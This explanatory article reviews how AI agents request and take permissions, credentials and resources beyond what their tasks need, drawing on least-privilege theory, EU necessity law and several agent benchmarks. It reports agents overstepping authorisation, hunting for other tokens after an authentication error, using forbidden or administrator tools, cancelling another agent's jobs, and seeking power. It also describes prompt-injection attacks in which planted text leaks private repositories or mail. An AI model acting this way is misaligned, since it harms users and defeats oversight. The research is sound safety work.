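# Checking whether AI agents need the resources and permissions they request

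## What do AI agents request, and why does it matter if they get too much?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an executable program that accepts defined arguments. Tools can write files, search the web, send emails or run commands on the computer.

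The model produces only text. When that text is a tool call, the surrounding software, called the runtime, parses the call, runs the tool and adds the result to a running record. The model then uses the updated record to produce its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the runtime reaches a step limit. For example, if a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, the agent calls a weather service, reads the reply and calls a second tool to write the file.

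That task needs very little access. But people also connect agents to their email, calendars, smart-home devices and stock trading accounts, and the tools for these need credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use certain permissions. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one code repository. A credential's scope is all the operations and resources it covers. Credentials give agents access to money as well as files. A brokerage login lets an agent trade, and a key to a paid service lets it run up a bill.

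Two further controls limit what an agent can do with its tools. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, commands and network connections the agent can use without asking. A budget caps how much of a resource, such as money or computing time, the agent may use in a given period. Budgets matter because permission to rent cloud machines does not by itself limit how many the agent rents.

### What happens at the moment of a request

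An agent makes a request when it asks for something it does not yet have, such as a permission, a credential, computing time, money or material. The overseer is the person, fixed rule or other model that decides whether to grant the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tire of the prompts can set up a sandbox, but they must then configure each new capability. They can also turn off all prompts or have a second model decide.

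In that last arrangement, the agent can continue its task after a refusal. It sees the refusal where a tool's result would appear, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user.

Agents can also gain access without requesting it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it might use. Often an agent doesn't need to ask, because somebody gave it a broad credential at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) therefore separates the tools an agent can call from the actions its user has authorised. An overseer who looks only at explicit requests will miss what the agent could already do.

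### Least privilege and the repository token

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that a program or user should have only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a coding assistant to show how far ordinary practice departs from the rule of least privilege. The assistant is connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories and discuss bugs and proposals as "issues". The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository. But the user has signed in with a classic personal access token, GitHub's older and broader kind of credential. The token's "repo" scope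 lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

The token allows more operations than the task needs, in more repositories than the task needs, and the two excesses multiply. Parkinson and colleagues extend the example to a user with 50 repositories. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task would use two. The assistant is over-privileged, meaning that it holds more permission than an available alternative requires. The alternative here is a newer type of token that the user can restrict to reading one repository.

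People may still use the broad token because the agent's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. With narrow tokens, each change of task requires an escalation, a move to a higher permission than the agent currently holds, and somebody has to approve it. Users who get a steady run of approval prompts tend to click through them.

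The example also shows the difference between access that is useful, needed, authorised and safe. Suppose the assistant, halfway through its summary, requests write access so that it can label the issues it has read. Labels might be useful, but the assistant doesn't need the access because it can write the summary without it. The user asked only for a summary and has not authorised any change to the repository. Whether the access is safe depends on what else the assistant has access to and what it reads. Access that the assistant needs can also be unsafe. It must read the issues to summarise them, but on a public repository those issues can be written by strangers.

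### What the excess costs

An agent's unused permissions cause harm only when something else fails, and they then determine how far the damage spreads.

Sometimes the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents records agents deleting branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, copying an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter the structure of a live database. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. An agent with read-only access could still have misunderstood these instructions, but it could not have deleted or altered anything.

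Hostile text can cause more harm than an accidental error. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Parkinson and colleagues cite an attack on GitHub agents that the security company Invariant Labs published in May 2025. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and make their contents public. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented the leak.

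The attack depended on a combination that Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. None of these permissions has to look alarming by itself, so an overseer who reviews each request separately can approve all three without noticing the combination.

Access can also become excessive over time. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells authorisation software, somebody usually grants an employee access to unblock a project or run a report, and nobody takes it back. With agents, something similar can happen within a single task. Zhou and Zhang describe sub-agents that carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and queued messages that go out after the user has withdrawn approval. Revoking a permission also does not undo its past use. Once an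 agent has read a private file, the contents remain in its working context, and it can still disclose them through any outward channel it has.

### Why agents go further than the task requires

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they serve equally well as reasons for an excessive request.

- Overeagerness. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
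- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own.
- Injected instructions. Planted text redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
- Goals of its own. The model is misaligned and pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

The company tuned its safeguards to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from internal testing. It wrote that it had not seen agents with goals of their own in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this. This is one developer's experience with its own models, and the published examples don't show how often each cause occurs.

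It can also be uncertain what a task will require. A user typically states a goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it, and the agent may discover only from intermediate results that it needs another file or a different tool. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's own machine or send them to a hosted service, which requires permission to disclose them to another party. Until the assistant chooses, nobody can list exactly what the job will require. Money and computing time are hard to predict for the same reason. An agent that has not yet found a bug cannot know how many test runs the repair will need.

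An agent that requests more than it needs at the start may be hedging sensibly because it does not yet know what the task requires. There may be no error, attacker or hidden aim behind the request. Better models would not eliminate this uncertainty, because some of the missing information is in files and services the agent has not yet examined. Such hedging also makes the overseer's work harder, because a request for write access to a second repository can look the same whether it comes from caution, confusion or a planted instruction.

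### People and ordinary software also hold more than they use

Excess access is much older than AI agents. Writers on agent security most often cite figures on cloud accounts and GitHub workflows, and both sets of figures need careful interpretation.

Workflows are scripts that test or publish code automatically when an event occurs, such as a proposed change. GitHub gives each run a temporary token for the repository. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows and classed 99.8% of them as over-privileged. In effect, they counted the workflows that kept GitHub's default, which gave every workflow write access unless its author changed a setting. Only about 900 workflows (0.2%) included that setting. The researchers reasoned that most workflows should not change code, but they did not work out what each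 one needed. Some presumably had a legitimate reason to write, since the study selected repositories in which workflows had left a trace of activity. The selection also relied on records up to July 2021, the same year in which GitHub introduced finer permissions.

In February 2023 GitHub (2023) made the token read-only by default for new organisations, but left existing ones unchanged. That June, when it announced a monitoring tool, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they did not need. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) followed 18,938 workflows and found that the share stating no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

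*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), which now covers workflows collected in October 2026, gives a count closer to actual need. It examined the jobs that make up each workflow and found that in 46.3% of 12,915 jobs, at least one step held a permission that only another step needed. The 99.8% figure uses a different definition, so comparing the two does not show that the rate fell by half.

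Moazen and colleagues also ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged and observed excess permissions in 38. The number dropped to 14 when they excluded three permissions to read what is already open to everyone on a public repository. Much of the excess was therefore harmless, but not all of it. In another 42 over-privileged jobs from popular repositories, an average of about six steps per job had write access when only one needed it. An attacker could exploit any of the extra steps. In March 2025, an attacker took over a single widely used workflow component and made it print secret credentials into logs, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

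The figure usually cited for cloud accounts is that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, use 1% of the permissions they hold. It comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments and also found that over 60% of identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2%, across 209 million identities. Microsoft was selling a product for trimming permissions at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasize how many go unused.

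The employee data suggest that dormant accounts explain much of that gap. Oso found that 2.4 million workers used 4% of their permissions for business applications over 90 days, but the figure was 17% among workers who did anything at all in an application. A permission that goes unused for 90 days may also still be necessary. For example, the right to restore a backup may go unused for years before it is essential.

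An agent that works under an employee's account inherits these surplus permissions. A person with thousands of unused permissions will mostly ignore them for lack of time or interest, but an agent works faster and without breaks, and it may try whatever the account allows. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 52% of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems, and 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary. These figures reflect respondents' impressions of the access organisations grant, and don't measure how much of it agents use.

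## What does it mean for a request to be necessary?

Researchers reached very different figures for excess access in GitHub workflows partly because they meant different things by a "necessary" permission. A job often has several minimal sets of permissions, although the principle of least privilege assumes it has only one. Which set an agent needs can depend on how long the user will wait and how much risk of failure they accept.

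### Sufficient, minimal and indispensable

A set of permissions is sufficient for a task if an agent with those permissions can do the task. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any permission from it would leave the agent unable to do the task. A permission is indispensable if every sufficient set contains it.

Suppose the coding assistant has to fetch comments from discussions in a private repository. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, a restricted token needs permission to read either issues or pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The task therefore has two minimal sets, each with one permission. A token with both is sufficient but not minimal. Neither permission is indispensable, because the other can replace it.

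Small changes to the task can change which permissions are necessary. If the assistant must also list the open issues, GitHub requires permission to read issues. If the repository is public, the assistant can list the issues and read the comments without any permission, so it doesn't need even a read-only token.

Either of two permissions would let the assistant read the comments, so neither is indispensable. An overseer who granted only indispensable permissions would refuse both, and the assistant could not do the task. Granting any minimal set avoids that problem but doesn't settle which one to grant. One permission exposes bug reports and the other exposes unfinished code, and neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) traces such ties to the table that matches permissions to operations, so they can occur even when the task and the way of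 doing it are fixed.

Whether a set of permissions is minimal also depends on which permissions are available. With GitHub's classic tokens, accessing a private repository's issues requires the broad "repo" scope, which is minimal because users can't remove part of it. When GitHub (2022) introduced newer tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, the classic tokens became excessive for the same task.

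### When a choice is over-privileged

To prefer one sufficient option over another, an overseer needs a ranking. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, assign each tool a privilege level and use the levels to define an over-privileged choice. If an agent working on task x selects tool tₕ at step i, the choice is over-privileged when:

there is a tool tₗ in Uᵢ(x) with p(tₗ) < p(tₕ)

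The symbols have the following meanings:

- p(t) is the privilege level of tool t.
- S(x) is the set of available tools that are each sufficient for task x.
- Uᵢ(x) is the part of S(x) that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i.
- tₗ is any tool in Uᵢ(x) with a lower privilege level than the tool the agent chose.

In words, an agent's choice of tool is over-privileged if a less powerful tool would have done the job and was still available. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a user's calendar. A narrow tool reads only the calendar, and a broader one reads the whole workspace, including emails and files. The agent makes an over-privileged choice if it starts with the broader tool, or if it switches to it after a temporary connection error, because the error does not show that the calendar tool can't answer the question. If the calendar tool could not open the calendar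 in question, it would not belong to S(x), and the broader tool might be justified.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark on this definition, which simplifies in two ways. First, it ranks all tools on one scale. In their survey of real tools, the scale ran from public read-only operations at level 1 to destructive or security-critical ones at level 5. Permissions to read issues and to read pull requests would probably share a level, in which case neither choice would count as over-privileged. But somebody has to decide whether reading private mail ranks above or below posting in public, because the formula doesn't determine the ranking. Second, the definition compares single tools that can each finish the task alone. For a task that needs several permissions at once, an overseer would have to rank whole sets of permissions.

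Whether a request is necessary depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of a skill, an add-on of instructions and code for an agent, that collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to a preset address. Both actions fit the task if the user asks for a repository analysis that includes those details and for the report to be sent. They are excessive if the user asks only for a repository analysis.

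### Useful, safe and authorised

A request can be useful without being necessary. For example, suppose an agent has to run a set of tests and asks for a faster machine, which would finish them in 20 minutes instead of an hour. If the user has set no deadline, the faster machine isn't necessary, because the agent can run the tests on the machine it has.

A request can be necessary without being safe. To clear obsolete records from a live database, an agent needs permission to delete records. If it misreads the condition that marks a record as obsolete, it will delete current ones, and without a backup the loss is permanent. Conversely, permission to read a company's published manuals is safe to give to almost any agent, including one that doesn't need them for its task.

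An agent may also need access that it is not authorised to use. Suppose a build fails because of a fault in a library that another team maintains, and the only repair is to change the library. The user's account has write access to the library, so the agent's credential would work, but the user asked for a repair to one project and may have no authority to approve changes to another team's code. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) both warn that a valid credential does not by itself confer that authority. A user may also authorise access that the agent does not need, for example by telling it to work on the live database when a copy would do.

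These distinctions matter because each problem has a different remedy. If the agent doesn't need what it requests, the overseer can refuse and the task can still go ahead. If the agent needs something unsafe, refusing ends the task, so the overseer may prefer to add supervision or a backup. If the request isn't authorised, the agent has to get authorisation from someone who can grant it, however strong the evidence of need.

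### Need beforehand and use afterwards

A permission can be necessary even if the agent never uses it, just as a fire extinguisher can be necessary even if there is never a fire. Suppose an agent requests the right to restore a backup, then makes a change that succeeds. A log of what the agent used would show that right as excess. But the agent could not know beforehand that the change would succeed, so the right was necessary if the user wanted protection against a failed change.

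Logs can also make unnecessary access look necessary. An agent that answers the calendar question with the workspace tool has used its workspace access, even though it didn't need to. Whether an agent needs access depends on its alternatives, which a record of use does not list.

Yang and colleagues judge need by what the agent knew when it chose, since Uᵢ(x) contains whatever the agent had not ruled out by then. But S(x) does not depend on what the agent knows, so an agent could overlook a sufficient tool that is poorly described. They reduced this risk in their tests by having two models, and then human reviewers, confirm that each tool was sufficient.

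An overseer must decide on a live request before seeing whether the agent uses what it asked for, but records of use can inform the next decision. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent's owner periodically review the permissions it holds by default. Unused permissions become candidates for removal, and those the agent repeatedly requests become candidates for addition. They leave the additions to the owner because frequent use is evidence of need but does not show that permanent access is safe.

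### How much is necessary?

A single task can have several defensible answers to how much money or computing time it needs. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and each attempt costs $2 to test and has a one-in-four chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. The agent could succeed with as little as $2. It needs four attempts on average, so the expected cost is $8. But with exactly $8, it fails if the first four attempts fail, which has a probability of (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

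| Budget | Attempts | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | 75% |
| $8 | 4 | 32% |
| $22 | 11 | 4.2% |
| $34 | 17 | 0.8% |
| $50 | 25 | 0.08% |

If the user accepts a 5% chance of failure, the agent needs $22. In this case, all $14 of padding above the expected sum is a reserve against bad luck, and the agent will usually return most of that reserve. If it stops at the first success, it spends about $7.66 on average, so an auditor who looked only at spending would conclude that it had asked for nearly three times what it needed.

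No budget in the table makes success certain, so an agent that could choose its own tolerance for failure could justify almost any sum. The user or overseer therefore has to set that tolerance. The agent's estimate of its chance of success matters just as much. If each attempt works one time in ten, reducing the chance of failure to 5% takes 29 attempts and $58. Real attempts are also rarely independent. If ten repairs fail because the agent has misunderstood the bug, the eleventh will probably fail too, and a larger budget won't help much.

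A definition of "necessary" must also specify an acceptable delay. If each attempt takes an hour, one machine can make 11 attempts in 11 hours. A user who needs the repair within three hours, at the same 5% risk, needs four machines working at once. Without that deadline, the three extra machines would be useful but not necessary. Whether a permission is necessary also depends on the acceptable delay, since an agent can often do without write access to a repository if it can prepare the change and wait for a person to apply it.

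To include all of this in the definition of sufficiency, let ε be the acceptable chance of failure and d the acceptable delay. A set of permissions and resources is sufficient if, given what the agent could know when it asked, it gives the agent at least a 1 − ε chance of completing the task within d. A set is still minimal if removing anything from it would make it insufficient, and a permission is still indispensable if every sufficient set contains it.

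### The European legal test

European data protection law has a developed test of necessity for a similar problem, in which a government or company that wants access to personal data has to show that it needs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle such data, published a guide for legislators called *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017). Under the guide, legislators must describe the proposed measure, identify the rights it limits, define its objective, and then choose an effective option that is less intrusive than other ways of achieving that objective.

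A measure is necessary only if it addresses a concrete problem that evidence shows to exist. Usefulness, convenience and cost savings are not enough. Alternatives count against the measure only if they are real and comparably effective, though several weaker ones can qualify in combination. Each part of the measure must also be necessary by itself. For example, a legislator who shows that the police need certain records must still show that they need to keep them for five years. Similarly, an agent would separately justify the operations, the resources and the length of access that it requests.

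In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test to online train ticket sales. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) reports its finding that this was not "objectively indispensable" to the contract, because the company could address customers in neutral terms. The court's standard is less strict than the definition above. Covington's *CJEU finds customers title is not necessary data* (2025) explains that a requirement fails if less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the objective just as effectively. This is close to Yang and colleagues' comparison with a lower-privilege tool.

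Whether a request is necessary can depend on how someone words its purpose. In 2011, when the EU was considering whether to publish the names of people who received farm subsidies, the European Data Protection Supervisor advised that names would be indispensable if the public was meant to check how recipients spent the money. If the aim was only to check how EU institutions spent their budget, the need for names was less obvious. The wording of a user's instructions to an agent matters in the same way. "Summarise the open issues" requires no write access, but "keep the issue list in order" probably does. An agent that can restate its own task in broader terms can therefore make more access necessary.

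A measure must pass the necessity test before it goes on to the proportionality test, which weighs its benefits against the harm to people's rights. The EDPS (2020) lists possible safeguards at that stage, such as a narrower scope or an expiry date. Testing necessity first separates the question of whether access is needed from the question of whether it is safe, and it saves the effort of weighing the risks of access that nobody needs.

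The legal test suits agents less well when the safer alternative needs far more resources. The EDPS considers savings only at the proportionality stage, so a proposed measure can be judged unnecessary even if the alternative is more expensive. An agent's overseer, however, may reasonably treat a safer method as unavailable if it would use a hundred times the computing budget. The test also sets no numerical threshold for "comparably effective", so an overseer still has to decide how much extra risk of failure is tolerable.

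### Exploration

Need is hard to define when an agent is exploring, because the agent may not know what a file is for until it has read it. Suppose one of 20 log files records the cause of a fault, and the agent has no evidence about which one. Each file has a 5% chance of being the right one, so a request for any particular file seems hard to justify. But the agent must be able to read all 20 to be certain of finding the cause, even though 19 of them will look unnecessary afterwards.

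When an agent doesn't know which file it needs, the overseer can still apply the definition by treating the search as the task. "Find the cause of this fault" is a concrete purpose, unlike "look for anything useful". The overseer can then grant access to all 20 log files at once or make the agent request them one at a time. With one request per file, the agent opens 10.5 files on average before it finds the cause, which nearly halves the exposure but requires about ten approvals. If the logs contain nothing private, the approvals are probably not worth the delay.

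An agent that is still looking for a fault does not usually need the permissions that the repair will require. In a simulated example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent asked to fix a failing build first requests only read access. Six minutes later, after finding the fault, it requests write access, and it gives up both after another six minutes. If it had requested read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, it would have had write access for more than three times as long. Requesting write access then would also have been premature, because the agent did not yet know whether the repair involved changing that code.

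### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent can need every permission it requests even when the combination is unsafe. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this problem for prompt injection. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta advises that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The three properties are a slightly broader version of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

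Meta's example is an assistant that summarises new mail, consults the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker could send it an email telling it to collect and forward private messages. Restricting any one of the assistant's three abilities blocks this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

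Meta acknowledges that some tasks need all three properties. Each of the agent's requests is then necessary, because the task would be impossible without it. Meta says such an agent should not work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. Whether a request is safe therefore depends on what the agent already has. Parkinson and colleagues would also count what it held earlier in the session, since it keeps what it has read. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identify limits on combined permissions as one of the main unresolved gaps.

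The rule can also help in choosing between minimal sets of permissions. If one set would give the agent the third property and another would not, the second is safer, even if each of its permissions ranks just as high. But an agent can comply with the rule and still have more permissions than it needs, and Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. For example, a coding agent that reads only trusted material satisfies the rule even if it can access and change a company's production systems when its task involves only one of them.

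## Do agents take more than their tasks need?

Agents often take more than their tasks need, but the rate in experiments ranges from zero to more than 80% of runs, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count uses of an administrator's tool where an ordinary one would do. Others count actions the user never authorised, or attempts to gain lasting control of a computer system. To interpret a rate, readers also need to know how the researchers decided what the task required and whether the agent could have finished without the excess.

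### Choosing the more powerful tool

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark ToolPrivBench from their definition of an over-privileged choice. In each of its 544 scenarios, an agent receives a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Any one of the six can do the whole task. Models and human reviewers confirmed this from each tool's name and description, and the reviewers discarded any scenario in which an ordinary tool fell short. An automated check also removed scenarios whose wording made the ordinary tools sound weak.

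Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it, and works the second time. The powerful tools work immediately. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a message that the service was temporarily unreachable and the agent should retry. Instead of retrying, Qwen3-4B, a small model, switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks.

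Six of the eleven models in the main test used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest, at about 2.6%, calculated from the published breakdown by type of risk. Models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems.

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%. It started with the powerful tool in only five of these, so its rate before any error was 0.9%. It switched after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

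Real tools do not fail on every first call, so a model like GPT-5.2 would probably use excess privilege less often in everyday work. The agents' instructions also allowed them to try other tools after a failure, and did not mention privilege or forbid the powerful tools. The benchmark therefore shows whether agents used more privilege than they needed, not whether they disobeyed.

### Granting permissions to other programs

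Agents that operate a phone also have to decide whether to grant the permissions that apps request. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes a test of four models on 67 tasks in five Android apps. The researchers displayed a permission pop-up at the third step of each task. Each model did every task four times, once with a permission the task needed and three times with one it did not. For example, while the agent was setting an alarm, the clock app might request the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

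GPT-5 granted 25.6% of the unneeded permissions, Doubao 26.8%, Qwen 56.1% and Gemini 69.2%. Three experts who hadn't seen these results had checked which permissions each task needed. Any two of them agreed about 96% of the time on whether to allow a request, but only 75% of the time on how much the task needed it. The researchers marked one request as disputed, in which the contacts app requested access to the phone while the agent looked up a contact. The task doesn't strictly require that access, but many people look up a contact in order to call.

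The agents also refused permissions that tasks needed. GPT-5 granted only 67.6% of needed permissions, so its low rate of excess came partly from granting fewer permissions of any kind. The researchers then told the agents to identify the task and the permission, decide whether the permission was strictly necessary, and refuse it if it was not. Unneeded grants fell to 1.5% or less for every model, but needed grants also fell, to between 16.2% and 52.9%. Some combinations did better in a smaller test on calendar tasks. With the same instructions, Doubao granted all eight needed permissions and none of the eight unneeded ones.

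The agents' decisions also depended on which app requested the permission. During a calendar task, they granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the pop-up named the calendar app, but never when an otherwise identical pop-up named a music app. The task did not need the permission in either case, though it is sensible to be suspicious of a music app that interrupts a calendar task.

### Going beyond the user's instructions

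Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. They used these cases to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that agents carry out in a sandbox. For each task, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which specific actions it did not authorise. They left those actions technically possible but made sure that an agent could complete the task without them. They did not work out a minimal set of permissions.

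In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult an online forum. One agent found the correct fix, but it also posted some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply. In another task, the user asks for a sales target recorded in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing.

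Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with three runtimes and two levels of reasoning effort. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. It also varied with the runtime. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's runtime and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

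More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped, with rates of 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the researchers had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6% for the rest. Consultation may not have caused the whole difference, because an agent that is more cautious on a given task may both ask more and overstep less.

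Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of every five tasks they delegate. Their sample doesn't support such a general claim, because they built the tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep. The rate in everyday work is probably lower. However, they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, and agents may have overstepped in other ways.

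The information a runtime shows an agent can also affect whether the agent oversteps. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two copies of the same model prepare separate software releases on shared machines. Each was responsible for its own release but had permission to cancel the other's jobs. A simulation showed that an agent playing optimally could finish before the deadline without interfering. The simulation is the only evidence that interference was unnecessary, because the agent that started behind did not complete its release in any of 1,247 runs.

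Kanchi tested three models under several conditions, running each model 52 times per condition. No agent interfered when the list of possible actions left out the other agent's jobs, even though the tool for cancelling them was still available. Agents interfered most often when they were competing for reward and the list both included those jobs and stated the benefit of cancelling them. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The agents had the same permissions throughout.

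Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this setting and a second one, though each model had only 10 or 20 runs per condition. When the newer models gave reasons for refusing, they usually cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and much less often the limits of their own assignment. Such reasons might not stop an agent from taking access that looks harmless.

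### When the safe tool fails or an attacker intervenes

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would use a forbidden tool under pressure. Its 979 scenarios involve cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or sustains itself. Each agent has a safe tool and a dangerous one, and is told that both achieve the same result. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would cause.

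The safe tool then fails every time. As the agent keeps trying, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, a shortage of computing power or its own possible replacement. By the end, the models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 79.0%. Some models used it much less often without the messages, including OpenAI's o3, which did so in about 2.2% of scenarios.

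The safe tool never worked, so agents could finish the task only by using the forbidden one, even though this was unsafe and unauthorised. The result therefore shows how often agents break a rule when the alternative is failure, so it isn't a rate of unneeded access. Longer runs may also explain part of the increase under pressure. An agent had up to 12 turns without pressure and up to 156 with it, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted.

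The tool's name made a large difference for some models. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless. The warnings and the tool's function were the same in both cases.

An attacker can also direct an agent to misuse access it already has. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built a test environment called GrantBox, with 122 tools from ten real software packages for jobs such as managing cloud machines, databases and email. They gave agents ordinary requests and added prompt injections. The attacks succeeded an average of 84.80% of the time across four models. They succeeded less often against agents that planned all their steps in advance (79.05% on average) than against agents that chose each step as they went (90.55%).

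The model that wrote each request also listed the tools an agent would be expected to use. These lists could serve as a rough minimum for what each task needs, but the researchers reported only how often the attacks succeeded. The 84.80% figure shows how easily an attacker can exploit an agent's permissions, but it doesn't show how often agents take more than their tasks need without an attack.

### Seeking power

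*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports the lowest rates. The researchers looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Seven models acted as administrators of a sandboxed Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns per task, and the study covered 2,800 tasks in all.

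The researchers looked for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and concealment. For example, an agent asked to set up a remote login service might also add its own key, which would let it return later. They chose tasks that an agent could complete without any such step. A language model then checked the agent's commands and stated reasoning for actions that the task did not strictly require.

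This judge had no complete list of what each task required, so it faced much the same uncertainty as the agents. It flagged too many actions at first, so the researchers revised its instructions. In the final results it flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%.

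Even these cases may not all be attempts to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it often guessed what they involved and started on them early. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as hallucination, in which the model acted on instructions it had made up.

Other features of the method could make the rates too low. The judge did not count unneeded use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge passed, and the correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the rest. If it had missed power-seeking in 1% of those tasks, the total would rise from 40 to about 67. The judge did flag all 40 runs of a separate trial in which the researchers told an agent to seek power, but such open behaviour is easier to detect than subtle power-seeking.

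### Why the rates differ so much

Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights to get past an error. If the user allows this but the task doesn't require it, the agent has taken excess access for convenience. If the user has told it to work without those rights, it has overreached. If it keeps the rights to control the machine later or avoid being stopped, it is seeking power. One action can be all three, but researchers usually count only one in an experiment.

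| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Could the agent finish without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ToolPrivBench | Using a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained | Yes, by retrying | 2.6–64.9% by model |
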